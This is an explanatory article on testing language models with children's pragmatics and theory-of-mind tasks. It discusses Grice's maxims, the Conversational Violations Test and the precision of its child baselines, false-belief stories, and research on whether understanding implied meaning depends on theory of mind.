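# Comparing language models with children on pragmatics and theory of mind

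## How listeners recover what a speaker means, and how this is tested

Language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, learn from very large amounts of text to predict which words are likely to come next. Since the early 2020s, researchers have been giving these models tests that psychologists designed for children and comparing their scores with the children's. Many of the tests concern pragmatics, the study of how context and a speaker's intentions shape what an utterance conveys beyond its literal meaning. Others concern theory of mind, the ability to attribute beliefs, desires and intentions to others and use these to explain and predict behaviour. The two topics often appear together because a listener who works out an unstated meaning seems to be working out something about the speaker's mind.

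### Grice's maxims

Most research on unstated meaning starts from a philosopher's account of ordinary talk. Grice (1975), in *Logic and Conversation*, treated conversation as a cooperative effort. People who talk to each other have some purpose in common, even if it is vague and changes as they go, and at any moment that purpose makes some remarks unsuitable. Grice's cooperative principle is the general expectation that follows from this: each speaker will contribute what the purpose of the conversation requires at that point. Under it come four groups of more specific expectations, the maxims:

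- **Quantity:** give as much information as the exchange requires, and no more.
- **Quality:** do not say what you believe to be false, or what you lack adequate evidence for.
- **Relation:** be relevant.
- **Manner:** be clear, which means avoiding obscurity, ambiguity and needless length, and telling things in order.

Grice saw talking as one kind of rational, purposeful behaviour, and found parallels to its maxims outside conversation. Someone mending a car who needs four screws expects a helper to hand over four, not two or six. Someone who needs sugar for a cake does not expect salt. Grice also thought some maxims mattered more than others. He expected people to judge a long-winded speaker less harshly than a liar, and called the second half of Quantity (not giving more information than needed) "disputable", since too much information might only waste time, or might already be ruled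 out as irrelevant.

Grice left politeness off his main list of maxims. He mentioned "Be polite" as an example of the social, aesthetic and moral maxims that speakers also observe, and accepted that these can give rise to unstated meanings too, but he excluded them because they have no special connection with the purposes that talk serves. Surian, Baron-Cohen and van der Lely (1996), in *Are Children with Autism Deaf to Gricean Maxims?*, treated politeness like the other maxims in their Conversational Violations Test, in which a child hears two answers to a question and picks the one that breaks a maxim. Researchers who later gave the test to language models kept politeness in it.

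### From an odd reply to an unstated meaning

A speaker can fall short of a maxim in several ways, and the listener learns different things from each. A speaker may break one quietly, as a liar does, and the listener may be misled. A speaker may openly decline to cooperate ("my lips are sealed"). Two maxims may also clash. A person who is asked where a friend lives but does not know the town may answer "Somewhere in the South of France", which is less than the questioner needs but all that the speaker has evidence for. Finally, a speaker may flout a maxim, breaking it so openly that the listener looks for an unstated meaning. In Grice's example, a teacher writes a reference for a student who is applying for a philosophy job. The teacher praises only the student's English and attendance, and the reader gathers that the student is no good at philosophy.

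Grice used the term "implicature" for a meaning that the speaker intends the listener to infer but does not say. In his essay, "violating" an expectation of cooperative talk means quietly failing to meet it, but most later work on children and models uses the word for any failure to meet such an expectation, whether or not the speaker implies anything by it.

Askari, Zarrieß and colleagues (2025), in *Are BabyLMs Deaf to Gricean Maxims?*, give an example that is short enough to work through in full. Two colleagues are having lunch. One asks, "Did you talk to the boss about the promotion?" The other replies, "I really like this food." On Grice's pattern the listener could reason like this:

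1. The speaker has said that the food is good. That is neither a yes nor a no.
2. The remark has nothing to do with the question, so it breaks the maxim of Relation.
3. The speaker heard the question, understood it, and knows whether the conversation with the boss took place. So the irrelevance is no accident.
4. I have no reason to think the speaker has stopped cooperating altogether. The reply makes sense if the speaker does not want to discuss the promotion.
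5. The speaker knows that I can work this out, and has done nothing to stop me. So the speaker means me to understand that the subject is closed.

For the first two steps, the listener needs only the words, the question and a sense of what would count as an answer. In step 3, the listener attributes knowledge to the speaker, and the later steps depend on this. If the colleague misheard, the reply is odd and implies nothing. In step 4, the listener attributes a wish to the speaker. In step 5, the listener attributes to the speaker a belief about the listener's own reasoning and an intention based on that belief.

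Askari and colleagues add that the listener will probably also conclude that the colleague has not spoken to the boss. That conclusion is less certain, because someone who had asked for the promotion and been turned down might change the subject in the same way. Grice noted that when several explanations fit a remark equally well, the implicature is correspondingly indefinite. His closest example is a tea party where one guest insults an absent woman and another, after an appalled silence, remarks on the lovely weather. The second guest implies that nobody should discuss the insult and perhaps, more specifically, that the first guest has committed a social blunder.

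According to Grice, a listener may grasp an implicature intuitively, without going through these steps one by one, as long as an argument of this form could replace the intuition. A correct interpretation alone therefore does not show that a child or a model reasoned about the speaker's beliefs. Researchers disagree about how much of pragmatics requires theory of mind.

A listener can also stop after step 2. When a person is asked "How do you prefer your tea?" and answers "In a cup", a listener can tell that the answer is poor without knowing why the person gave it, and there may be no reason. Panzeri and Foppolo (2021), in *Children's and Adults' Sensitivity to Gricean Maxims*, call such cases unmotivated violations and give a reason not to take detecting them as evidence that a child understands implicature. Foppolo and colleagues had earlier tested five-year-olds who did not draw scalar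 implicatures, which are inferences from a weaker word to the denial of a stronger one. These children accepted "some" as a description of a scene where an adult would insist on "all". Yet most of them scored at or near the maximum on the Conversational Violations Test. That test presents two answers side by side, so a child need only pick the better one, and may have no objection to the worse one when it comes alone.

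### False-belief tests

The standard tests of theory of mind test the understanding of belief directly, without involving implied meaning. The idea of theory of mind came from chimpanzee research by Premack and Woodruff, who asked in 1978 whether the animals could anticipate what their caretakers would do. When psychologists turned to children, they needed a test that a child could not pass by describing the world as it is. If a character's belief is true, "where does she think the ball is?" and "where is the ball?" have the same answer, so the psychologists wrote stories in which the character's belief is false.

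The best-known test is the Sally-Anne story. *Theory of Mind in Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van Dijk and colleagues, 2023) retells it this way. Sally puts a ball in her box and leaves. While she is away, Anne moves the ball to her own basket. Sally comes back, and the child is asked where she will look for the ball. The right answer is the box. A child who says "the basket" has given the ball's real location, which Sally has no way of knowing. Some researchers then ask "Why?" to see whether the child can explain the answer. Psychologists call this a first-order test because it involves one belief about the world.

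Wellman, Cross and Watson (2001), in *Meta-Analysis of Theory-of-Mind Development*, pooled 178 studies that used tests of this type. Three-year-olds typically fail, while four- and five-year-olds often pass. The younger children tend to choose the object's real location rather than guess, so children's scores start below chance and rise above it during the preschool years. Wellman and colleagues found this pattern across countries and many versions of the test.

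Second-order tests are about what one person thinks another person believes. In van Duijn and colleagues' version of Perner and Wimmer's (1985) ice-cream-van story, Sally and Anne are in a park where an ice-cream van stands by the fountain. Anne runs home for her wallet. The ice-cream man decides to move to the swings and tells Sally so. Then, without Sally's knowledge, he meets Anne on the way and tells her as well. Sally goes to Anne's house, where Anne's mother says that Anne has gone to buy ice cream. The test question is where Sally thinks Anne went, and the correct answer is the fountain, because Sally does not know that Anne has heard about the move.

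A child who answers "the swings" is wrong, but that would be the correct answer to two easier questions, where the van is and where Anne actually went. *Five-Year-Olds' Systematic Errors in Second-Order False Belief Tasks* points out the same overlap in a story about hidden chocolate. This matters because the wrong answer may come from a child who reasons well about one person's belief but not yet about what one person thinks another believes. Bianco, Cornaggia and colleagues (2025), in *Desires and beliefs*, describe a study of five- and six-year-olds in which 17% answered second-order questions correctly and most errors appeared to be of this first-order kind.

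Children pass second-order tests at a less definite age than first-order ones. In the research that Bianco and colleagues review, the ability begins to emerge at five or six, about 65% of children succeed by seven, and typically developing children reach full accuracy by eleven. But the age depends heavily on which story is used. Children usually pass the original ice-cream story at about seven and a simplified story about a chocolate bar at about five. The two stories differ in length and in the number of characters and scenes, and researchers who tell the simpler one also give the child feedback on the questions as they go. Bianco and colleagues wrote new second-order stories for 59 children aged five to eight, and every age group scored below chance on the ones with false beliefs.

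These differences come from task demands, the skills a test requires besides the one it is meant to measure. A child has to follow the story, remember who saw what, hold back the answer that matches reality, and understand the question. Researchers usually add control questions, such as where the object is now and where the character first put it, to tell whether a child lost track of the story or misjudged the character's belief.

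### Two ways of testing a model

Researchers cannot give these tests to every language model the way they would to a child. Developers first train a model only to predict text, which produces a base model. A base model given a question may answer it or continue with another question, since both occur in text. Developers make instruction-tuned models, including commercial chatbots, by training a base model further on people's judgements of its replies, such as rankings of which reply is most suitable, so that it follows requests and gives answers people prefer.

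Researchers can question an instruction-tuned model directly. Van Duijn and colleagues gave each one an instruction, the story and the question, worded much like the questionnaire they gave to children, and then scored its written answer. For base models, they turned the questions into sentences to complete, such as "Sally will look for the ball in the". The format may affect the result. One GPT-3 model did much worse in their study than in earlier work, and they suspected this was because they had used open questions while the earlier researcher had used sentence completion.

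The other method is probability scoring, in which the researcher asks the model nothing about the answers. Askari and colleagues take a question and two possible answers, one that respects a maxim and one that violates it, and calculate how probable the model finds each answer after the question. For a model that predicts text from left to right, the calculation is

score = (1/n) × [log P(w₁ | question) + log P(w₂ | question, w₁) + … + log P(wₙ | question, w₁ … wₙ₋₁)]

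where w₁ to wₙ are the answer's n tokens, the words or pieces of words that the model works with. If the good answer gets the higher score, the model is right on that item. A model with no preference either way would be right about half the time.

Dividing by n keeps long answers from losing because of their length, but it can also determine which answer wins. Suppose that, for the question about tea, a model gives the two words of "With milk" probabilities of 0.2 and 0.3, and the three words of "In a cup" probabilities of 0.1, 0.5 and 0.4. The first answer is more probable as a whole (0.06 against 0.02), but its average log-probability is lower (about −1.41 against −1.30), so the model fails the item. Askari and colleagues acknowledge a related weakness: some strings of words are common everywhere and may score well whatever the question was.

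Probability scoring suits base models and removes some task demands, because the model does not have to understand an instruction or report a judgement. It therefore differs from the Conversational Violations Test given to children, who must follow a request to find the bad answer and then point to it. Tests of children differ from one another in a similar way. Researchers who recorded where infants looked, without asking them anything, reported success on simplified false-belief tests at 15 months, years before children can answer the question about Sally. Van Duijn and colleagues note that others attribute those results to processes simpler than understanding belief.

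### Why children, and what their scores are for

Children's tests are useful for studying language models partly because they are short, use simple words and require little knowledge of the world. When a model fails one, difficult vocabulary or missing facts are unlikely to be the reason. Children's scores also change with age, so researchers can compare a model with several age groups instead of only with adults. Panzeri and Foppolo had children and adults judge a speaker's answers one at a time, giving each a gold, silver or bronze medal. Preschoolers gave gold to almost 60% of the answers that broke a pragmatic rule, children in the first three years of primary school to about 37%, and adults to about 21%.

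Children are an obvious comparison for BabyLMs, which are language models trained on no more text than a child might encounter, at most 10 million or 100 million words. Askari and colleagues tested BabyLMs alongside a larger model trained on 3 trillion tokens, roughly 30,000 times the higher limit. If a model can acquire pragmatic skills from as much language as a child encounters, that would interest researchers who study how children acquire them.

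A child baseline is the score of a group of children on the same test as the model. Researchers use it in different ways, and a model can do well by one and badly by another. The simplest is to treat the children's average as a pass mark, which requires only one group of children. Askari and colleagues use their baseline partly in this way, and their BabyLMs score below it overall.

Researchers can also use a baseline to convert a model's score into an age equivalent, reporting, for example, that the model performs like a seven-year-old. This requires scores from several age groups and a test on which scores rise with age. The age equivalent also depends on the story used, as the ice-cream story showed. A model that passed both second-order stories would be equivalent to a seven-year-old on one and a five-year-old on the other.

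Researchers can also compare errors instead of scores, looking at which items are hard and what the wrong answers are. Askari and colleagues found that their BabyLMs, like the children, scored best on Quality and worst on Quantity, though the models' scores were much lower. Matching children's errors is in some ways harder than matching their scores. A program that picked box or basket at random on the Sally-Anne question would be right half the time, so it would outscore a typical group of young three-year-olds, who consistently choose the object's actual location.

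## The Conversational Violations Test and the eight children behind the 86% baseline

Askari and colleagues compare their models with eight children who scored 86% overall. Surian and colleagues had tested these children for a study of whether autistic children with fairly good grammar had a separate difficulty with pragmatics. The study had two comparison groups, one of typically developing children and one of children with specific language impairment, a condition in which a child's language develops poorly for no obvious reason. Every child in both comparison groups scored above chance, but most of the autistic children did not.

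A handful of typically developing children is enough for a result like that, since the researchers mainly needed to see that such children can do the task. A baseline for language models has to be more exact, because the children's actual percentage determines whether a model that scores 70% has beaten them. Researchers who compare maxim by maxim need five such percentages to be roughly accurate.

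### Three puppets and 25 questions

The Conversational Violations Test uses recorded conversations between three puppets. One puppet asks a question, the other two answer it, and the child says which one gave the silly or funny answer. The test has 25 exchanges, five for each kind of violation. Two kinds violate the maxim of Quantity. The bad answer gives too little information in Quantity I and too much in Quantity II. The other three kinds violate Quality, Relation and Politeness. The test has no items for Manner.

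Askari and colleagues reprint an exchange of each kind, along with the children's scores:

| Maxim | Question | Good answer | Answer the child should pick | Children's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quantity I | How do you prefer your tea? | With milk. | In a cup. | 0.58 |
| Quantity II | Who is your best friend? | My best friend is John. He goes to my school. | My best friend is Peter. He wears clothes. | 0.78 |
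| Quality | Where do you live? | I live in London. | I live on the moon. | 1.00 |
| Relation | What games do you know? | I know how to play football. | I know your name. | 1.00 |
| Politeness | Do you like my dress? | It's pretty. | I hate it. | 0.93 |

A child who guessed would get about half of the 25 answers right, and would get 18 or more only about 2% of the time. On the usual 5% criterion, 18 is the lowest score that counts as above chance. But a child could score 18 while failing every item on one maxim, so the finding that all the typically developing children scored above chance on the whole test does not show that they could detect each kind of violation.

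### How precise the scores are

Eight children each answered five items per maxim, for a total of 40 answers per maxim. The published scores correspond to 23 right answers on Quantity I, 31 on Quantity II, 40 on Quality, 40 on Relation and 37 on Politeness. That makes 171 out of 200, or 85.5%.

A confidence interval gives the range of underlying success rates that fit a result reasonably well. The Wilson interval suits small samples and proportions near 0 or 1. For a proportion p from n answers it is

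[p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n)

where z is 1.96 for a 95% interval. For Quantity I, p is 23/40 and n is 40, which gives 0.57 ± 0.15, or about 0.42 to 0.71. The interval for Quantity II is about 0.62 to 0.88 and the one for Politeness about 0.80 to 0.97. For the overall score it is about 0.80 to 0.90.

The Quantity I interval includes 0.5, the score expected from guessing. Eight children who guessed on every item would get 23 or more right about 21% of the time. These data are weak evidence that six- and seven-year-olds can do the Quantity I items, and a model that scores higher than the children here may have beaten a group that was close to guessing.

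These intervals are also probably too narrow. The formula treats the 40 answers as if they came from 40 different children, but answers from the same child tend to be correlated. If one of the eight children had misunderstood the instruction and kept choosing the sensible puppet, all five of that child's answers on each maxim would have been wrong, lowering each maxim's group score by up to 12.5 percentage points.

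A larger study gives some idea of how much this matters. In *Understanding violations of Gricean maxims in preschoolers and adults*, Okanda, Asada and colleagues (2015) gave a revised version of the test to Japanese children. The 23 five-year-olds averaged 3.83 out of 5 on Quantity I, with a standard deviation of 1.34. If every answer had been independent and equally likely to be right, the standard deviation would have been about 0.95, and the variance (the standard deviation squared) would have been about half as large as it was. If the same were true of the eight children, their 40 answers would carry about as much information as 20 independent ones, and the interval for Quantity I would widen to about 0.36 to 0.76.

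The effect may have been smaller than that. *Bilingualism and conversational understanding in young children* (Siegal, Iozzi and Surian, 2009) reports scores for 20 Italian children about the same age as Okanda's five-year-olds. Their Quantity I scores varied no more than would be expected if each answer were independent of the others. But neither calculation accounts for the choice of items, and five other questions about saying too little might have been easier or harder.

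The perfect scores on Quality and Relation are less certain than they look. Even with 40 independent answers, an underlying success rate of 0.91 is compatible with no mistakes. Perfect scores also hide any differences between the children or between the two maxims, because nobody can score higher. Some items are also very easy. For example, a child can reject the answer about living on the moon without knowing anything about the puppet who gave it, because nobody lives there.

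### Noticing a bad answer without interpreting it

The child only has to notice that one answer is odd, not say what the puppet meant. Okanda and colleagues give a more demanding example, in which someone walks into a dirty room and says, "What a beautiful room this is!", and the listener has to work out that the speaker is being sarcastic.

To test whether children understand flouting, researchers would have to give the speaker a reason for the odd answer and then ask what the speaker meant. The current scoring can count against a child who thinks of a reason. If a puppet is asked about a birthday present and answers "A present", a child might think the puppet is keeping a secret and decide that neither puppet was silly, but the test has no way to record that answer. Askari and colleagues make a similar point about the friend who "wears clothes", which would be useful information if everybody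 else were naked.

Okanda and colleagues suggest that young children may also find it difficult to follow the instruction to pick the bad answer because they have to hold back from choosing the puppet they prefer. Their four-year-olds were at chance on every maxim, but the scores on Relation had a standard deviation of 1.81, where independent answers would give about 1.11. Some children must have got most of these items right and others most of them wrong, which would happen if some were consistently choosing the sensible puppet.

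Children of this age show more ability in games. In an experiment that Okanda and colleagues describe, Eskritt and colleagues hid a sticker under one of four coloured cups and let children aged three to five ask one of two puppets for help. A cooperative puppet named the right cup, while a puppet that violated Relation said something like "I like cups". Children were better at learning to avoid the irrelevant puppet than puppets that broke other maxims. Young children can therefore use the difference between a helpful and an unhelpful speaker before they can point out the silly one on request.

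### Items that may not test the intended maxim

Surian's own later work casts doubt on the Quantity I items. When Siegal, Iozzi and Surian gave the 25-item test to 163 children aged three to six in Italy and Slovenia, some children would not accept "A bicycle" as an answer to "What did you get for your birthday?" In another item, about how the puppet preferred milk, "in a cup" was meant to be the silly answer and "with biscuits" the good one, but Slovenian children often thought "in a cup" was fine. The researchers explained that children in Slovenia commonly drink milk straight from a bottle, so "in a cup" was informative. They concluded that such items might not test Quantity at all and gave more weight to the other four maxims.

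The following year, the test's first author and colleagues left out the Quantity I items and used a 20-item test in *Bilingualism Accentuates Children's Conversational Understanding* (Siegal, Surian and colleagues, 2010). The original eight children's lowest score was on the Quantity I items, and it is the easiest of their scores for a model to beat. Without those items, the children would have 148 right answers out of 160, and their overall score would rise from 86% to 92.5%.

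Panzeri and Foppolo, in *Children's and Adults' Sensitivity to Gricean Maxims*, object to the test's Quantity II label. One of the bad answers describes a breakfast egg as hard-boiled and "cooked in hot water in a sauce pan". They argue that the second phrase adds no information and is only long-winded, so the answer would breach Manner (be brief). Grice's own example of too much information was a speaker who is asked whether something is true and also volunteers how certain it is and what the evidence is. The objection fits the egg answer better than the one about the friend who wears clothes, since that answer does add a fact, though a useless one.

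It is hard to decide which answer is right on the Politeness items. Okanda's adults chose the rude puppet only 72% of the time, though they scored at least 92% on every other maxim. Some of them explained that telling the truth can be kinder, for instance when a friend is wearing something unsuitable. Some of the children said their teachers had told them not to be rude. The eight children scored 0.93, higher than Okanda's adults, but a higher score on these items may reflect a simpler rule about politeness.

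The choice of items may explain an apparent cultural difference. In the 2010 study by Siegal and colleagues, Japanese-speaking children did worse on Quality than on any other maxim. The researchers suggested that these children might be slower to call an untruthful answer silly if it seemed meant to match what the questioner expected. Okanda and colleagues first tested the Japanese items on 30 adults, rewrote some and removed those with low scores. They also had the puppets speak in a neutral tone. In their study, Quality was one of the two easiest maxims for five- and six-year-olds, and they concluded that the earlier result might have come from unsuitable items.

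### What larger groups of children score

Okanda and colleagues used 30 items, covering the five original types and a new one for ambiguity. In an ambiguity item, a puppet asked to choose between tea and milk answers "Maybe tea or maybe milk." Participants watched the puppets on video and picked the silly or rude answer. The paper reports 62 children, but its group sizes and statistics imply 60. The table below compares their scores with those of the original eight children and the older children (aged four years nine months to six years) in the second experiment by Siegal and colleagues (2009). The overall figures are averages over the five maxims shared by all three studies.

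| Group | Quantity I | Quantity II | Quality | Relation | Politeness | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Surian: 8 children, about 6–7 | 0.58 | 0.78 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.93 | 0.86 |
| Okanda: 17 four-year-olds | 0.58 | 0.41 | 0.53 | 0.56 | 0.52 | 0.52 |
| Okanda: 23 five-year-olds | 0.77 | 0.52 | 0.83 | 0.86 | 0.60 | 0.71 |
| Okanda: 20 six-year-olds | 0.81 | 0.64 | 0.89 | 0.95 | 0.78 | 0.81 |
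| Okanda: 21 adults | 0.97 | 0.92 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.72 | 0.92 |
| Siegal: 20 Italian speakers | 0.75 | 0.63 | 0.82 | 0.84 | 0.80 | 0.77 |
| Siegal: 20 Slovenian speakers | 0.68 | 0.66 | 0.91 | 0.78 | 0.95 | 0.80 |
| Siegal: 20 bilingual children | 0.66 | 0.80 | 0.93 | 0.93 | 0.96 | 0.86 |

Okanda's Japanese six-year-olds, with a mean age of six years and four months, are the closest match to the original eight children. Using them as the baseline would lower the overall score from 86% to 81%, which is within the uncertainty of the original figure. Scores on single maxims would change much more, with Quantity I rising by about 23 percentage points, Quantity II and Politeness each falling by about 14, and Quality falling by about 11. A model that scored 70% on Quantity I would be well ahead of the original children but behind the Japanese children.

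The hardest maxim also changes, from Quantity I for the original eight children to Quantity II for Okanda's five- and six-year-olds. Okanda and colleagues kept only items that adults tended to get right, which may have removed some of the confusing Quantity I questions. The language, the instruction and the exact ages also differed, so it is hard to say how much of the change comes from the children.

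Siegal's bilingual children spoke mainly Slovenian and attended preschools that taught in Italian. They took the test in Italian and scored higher overall than the Italian-speaking children, despite having smaller Italian vocabularies. At about five and a half, they scored 86%, the same as the original six- and seven-year-olds, while children of the same age who spoke only one language scored 77% or 80%. The researchers thought that coping with a weaker language might make children pay more attention to what speakers are trying to convey. The baseline for this age could therefore differ by six to nine points depending on whether a researcher tests monolingual or bilingual children.

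On the 20-item version, 59 monolingual Japanese children in the 2010 study averaged 15.3, or about 77%, while the original eight would have scored 92.5%. The Japanese children were younger, about five and a half on average, so age probably explains some of the gap. The researchers also cautioned that the test covers only a few themes common in children's conversations and is not a comprehensive measure of conversational understanding.

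Panzeri and Foppolo tested the largest group of school-age children, but had them award medals to single answers rather than choose between two puppets. Their participants were 45 preschoolers, 118 children in the first three years of primary school and 36 adults, all in Italy. Participants saw what a boy called Bruno had done, then heard him answer a question about it from Elm, a blindfolded puppet. Bruno might draw a cat and a dog and say, "I drew a dog". Asked about a favourite shirt, which was red with a monkey on it, he might say it had two sleeves and a hole for the head. The table shows how often participants withheld the gold medal.

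| Bruno's answer | Preschoolers | Schoolchildren | Adults |
|---|---|---|---|
| False | 92% | 97% | 99% |
| Too little information | 53% | 84% | 97% |
| Irrelevant | 43% | 79% | 97% |
| Needlessly long | 40% | 55% | 69% |
| Events in the wrong order | 32% | 48% | 47% |

These percentages cannot simply replace the original scores, because a child who handed out medals at random would withhold gold two-thirds of the time, while a child who guessed on the puppet test would be right half the time. The children did not choose medals at random, though, since the schoolchildren gave gold to 93% of Bruno's true and adequate answers and the preschoolers to 98%.

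If researchers used the schoolchildren's figures as a baseline, Quality would fall slightly, from 100% to 97%, but Relation would fall from 100% to 79%. The schoolchildren were six to nine years old, so youth does not explain the drop in Relation. Quantity I would rise from 58% to 84%. Quantity II would fall from 78% to 55% if its closest equivalent, needlessly long answers, were used. Politeness would have no new figure, because Panzeri and Foppolo did not test it.

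The adults were lenient about long answers too, giving gold to 31% of them. Panzeri and Foppolo suggest that listeners mind a violation less when they can still work out what happened. A listener can guess that "a fruit with yellow peel" that monkeys like is a banana, but can't tell from "I drew a dog" that there was also a cat.

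## Whether children need theory of mind to understand implied meaning

Surian and colleagues gave the Conversational Violations Test to autistic children to test the idea that these children struggle in conversation because they have particular difficulty attributing beliefs and intentions to other people. If this is right, typically developing children do well on the test partly because they can think about other people's minds. Researchers who give the test to language models often adopt this explanation of the children's scores along with the scores themselves.

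### The argument from intention

According to this explanation, implicatures are intended by definition, so to understand one, a listener must work out what the speaker intends. An intention is a mental state, so anyone who understands an implicature has used theory of mind.

Mazzaggio and Surian (2018), in *A diminished propensity to compute scalar implicatures is linked to autistic traits*, give the example of one person asking, "Do you want to come out for a drink?" and another replying, "I have a job interview tomorrow." The reply does not state a refusal, and in another context it would not be one. On this argument, the listener understands it as a refusal by recognising that the speaker intends it as one.

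But the listener can reach the same conclusion in fewer steps, without considering what the speaker meant to convey. People with an interview in the morning usually stay in the night before, so the listener can predict from general knowledge that this person probably will too.

Mazzarella and Noveck (2021), in *Pragmatics and mind reading*, describe a proposal by Sperber that allows for such shortcuts. Sperber distinguished three strategies for listeners. A naively optimistic listener accepts the first interpretation that seems relevant enough, without representing the speaker's mental states. A cautiously optimistic listener looks for an interpretation that the speaker might have thought was relevant. A sophisticated listener looks for one that the speaker might have thought the listener would find relevant.

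Suppose a speaker asks for "the red cup" when there are two, and a screen hides one of them from the speaker. A naively optimistic listener may hand over the hidden cup because it is nearer. A cautiously optimistic listener realizes that the speaker must mean the visible one. If there is only one red cup, both listeners hand it over, so the result doesn't show which strategy a listener used.

Researchers have relied mostly on two methods to test whether children use theory of mind to understand implied meaning. They have compared groups of children who differ in how well they do on theory-of-mind tests, and checked whether individual children's theory-of-mind scores predict their pragmatic scores after controlling for vocabulary and grammar.

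### Evidence from autistic and deaf children

In Surian and colleagues' 1996 study, all the children with specific language impairment scored above chance, but most of the autistic children did not. This makes weak language a less likely explanation for the autistic children's scores. The autistic children who did better on the test tended to be those who could attribute false beliefs.

Children with language impairment could score above chance, though, and still find the test harder than other children do. An Italian study, *I bambini con Disturbo Specifico del Linguaggio (DSL) sono sensibili alle violazioni delle massime conversazionali?*, compared 12 preschoolers with language impairment and 16 typically developing preschoolers of similar IQ on the same test. The children with language impairment scored significantly lower, so language ability seems to affect the score, at least before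 school age.

Happé (1993) tested a more detailed prediction in *Communicative competence and theory of mind in autism*. The prediction came from relevance theory, Sperber and Wilson's account of communication, in which listeners look for an interpretation worth the effort of finding it. As Mazzarella and Noveck explain, Happé matched three kinds of expression to three levels of theory of mind. Similes should require none, since a listener can take "like" literally. Metaphors should require first-order theory of mind, and irony second-order. Autistic participants' results on the three kinds of expression largely matched their results on theory-of-mind tests. The results also suggested that some autistic people do come to attribute mental states.

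The case for theory of mind is clearest with irony. In one of Happé's stories, David is baking a cake and adds the eggs without removing the shells. His father says, "What a clever boy you are, David!" Andrés-Roqueta and Katsos (2017), in *The Contribution of Grammar, Vocabulary and Theory of Mind in Pragmatic Language Competence*, give two reasons why a child needs theory of mind here. The child must avoid taking the words literally and concluding that the father thinks David is clever, and must also take into account the father's actual belief, which conflicts with what he said.

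A child might get by with the rule that a plainly undeserved compliment means its opposite. But if the father had not seen the shells go in, the compliment could be sincere. To tell the two cases apart, the child would have to know what the father had seen.

Some researchers have found the same association outside autism. Andrés-Roqueta and Katsos cite a 2008 study by Filippova and Astington in which typically developing children who understood irony better also did better on false-belief tests.

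Deaf children provide a different kind of comparison, because some have much less access to conversation than others for reasons that have nothing to do with how their brains develop. Surian, Tedoldi and Siegal (2009), in *Sensitivity to conversational maxims in deaf and hearing children*, gave a test of maxim violations to three groups of deaf children aged six to eleven:

- native signers from deaf families whose schools taught in both sign and spoken language;
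- native signers from deaf families whose schools taught only through speech;
- children from hearing families who learned to sign late and whose schools taught only through speech.

The first group detected violations of Quality and Relation as well as hearing children aged six and seven did, and better than the other two groups. The second group had signed at home from the start, so early sign language was not enough by itself. The language used at school seems to have mattered too.

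Surian and colleagues noted that these results fit earlier findings that deaf children who learn to sign late are also slower to pass false-belief tests. A delay in theory of mind could therefore explain their difficulty with maxims. But children who miss out on conversation also have fewer chances to learn what counts as a good answer, which could lower their scores even if theory of mind played no part. Comparing the groups cannot separate these two explanations.

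### Taking vocabulary and grammar into account

Language creates a similar problem in studies of autism. Children need language to follow both a false-belief story and a conversation, so those with better language may do well on tests of theory of mind and of implied meaning even if neither ability depends on the other. Andrés-Roqueta and Katsos describe work by Norbury that addressed this problem by testing how well children understood metaphors and idioms. Norbury compared autistic children with and without language impairment, children who had only language impairment, and typically developing children of the same age. Both groups with language impairment had difficulty, while autistic children without it did as well as the typically developing children. Language and world knowledge predicted the scores, but theory of mind did not.

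Norbury's finding contradicts Happé's result for metaphor. A review by Kalandadze and colleagues, which pooled 41 experiments on figurative language, supports Norbury. It found that the differences between autistic and typically developing groups were no longer statistically significant when researchers had matched the groups on language.

Studies of ordinary conversation have given mixed results. *Social communication in children with autism* (Hale and Tager-Flusberg, 2005) describes an earlier study by Capps and colleagues of 15 autistic children. Those who did better on false-belief tests contributed more new information to a conversation, but the association was no longer significant after the researchers controlled for language.

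Hale and Tager-Flusberg then tested 57 autistic children aged four to thirteen, using ten theory-of-mind tasks instead of false-belief tests alone. They also recorded each child talking with a parent and counted how often the child's remarks stayed on topic. This time theory of mind and conversational skill each made a separate contribution to the other. A year later the children stayed on topic more often, but their earlier theory-of-mind scores did not predict how much they improved. If theory of mind drove conversational skill, one would expect children who started with more of it to improve more, although a year may be too short to see this. One of the ten tasks was about lies and jokes, so the theory-of-mind score partly measured pragmatics.

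Andrés-Roqueta and Katsos proposed in 2017 that the results conflict because researchers use the word "pragmatics" for tasks with different demands. Tasks in what they call linguistic-pragmatics require only vocabulary, grammar and a grasp of conversational norms, while those in social-pragmatics also require the child to represent what somebody believes, wants or intends.

Their example of a linguistic-pragmatic task is judging the sentence "some of the apples are inside the boxes" when a picture shows all of them inside. The child needs to know that "all" would be more informative and that speakers should be informative enough. Child and speaker can both see the picture, so the child does not have to work out what the speaker knows.

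The same kind of inference can belong in either category, depending on the situation. Katsos (2021), in *The Implicature and Perspective-Taking Task*, gives the example of a speaker who is asked what is on a card and replies, "There are apples." The listener may infer that the card shows nothing else. If the speaker could see only half the card, that inference would be unjustified, and the listener would need to keep track of what the speaker could see to avoid making it.

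In *A distinction between linguistic- and social-pragmatics helps the precise characterisation of pragmatic challenges*, Andrés-Roqueta and Katsos (2020) tested the proposal on 80 Spanish-speaking children in four groups of 20. One group was autistic and another had developmental language disorder, the newer name for specific language impairment. The other two groups were typically developing, one the same age as the autistic group and the other younger but matched to it on a grammar test. Each child took four language tests and two first-order false-belief tests, one of them a version of the Sally-Anne story.

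To test linguistic-pragmatics, the researchers had a cartoon "Cavegirl" describe how many boxes contained an object, and the child said whether she was right. They scored the child's answers to 24 descriptions that were true but not informative enough. To test social-pragmatics, they used six Strange Stories, in which a character says something not literally true, such as a joke, a white lie or an ironic remark. The child had to explain why the character said it.

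On the Cavegirl task, the autistic children did about as well as the children with language disorder and the younger children with similar grammar. Typically developing children of their own age did better. On the Strange Stories, the autistic children scored below all three other groups.

The researchers then pooled the 40 autistic and language-disordered children and measured how well their other scores predicted their pragmatic scores. They entered age first, then language, theory of mind, and finally diagnosis. The percentages below are shares of the variance in pragmatic scores, a measure of how much those scores differ between children.

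| | Cavegirl | Strange Stories |
|---|---|---|
| Explained by all four measures | 27% | 61% |
| Explained by language | 17% | 16% |
| Explained by theory of mind | no significant contribution | 20% |

The pattern fits the proposal, but both theory-of-mind results need some caution. With only 40 children, this kind of analysis would miss a real contribution of 7% about half the time. It can rule out a large role for theory of mind in the Cavegirl task, but not a small one.

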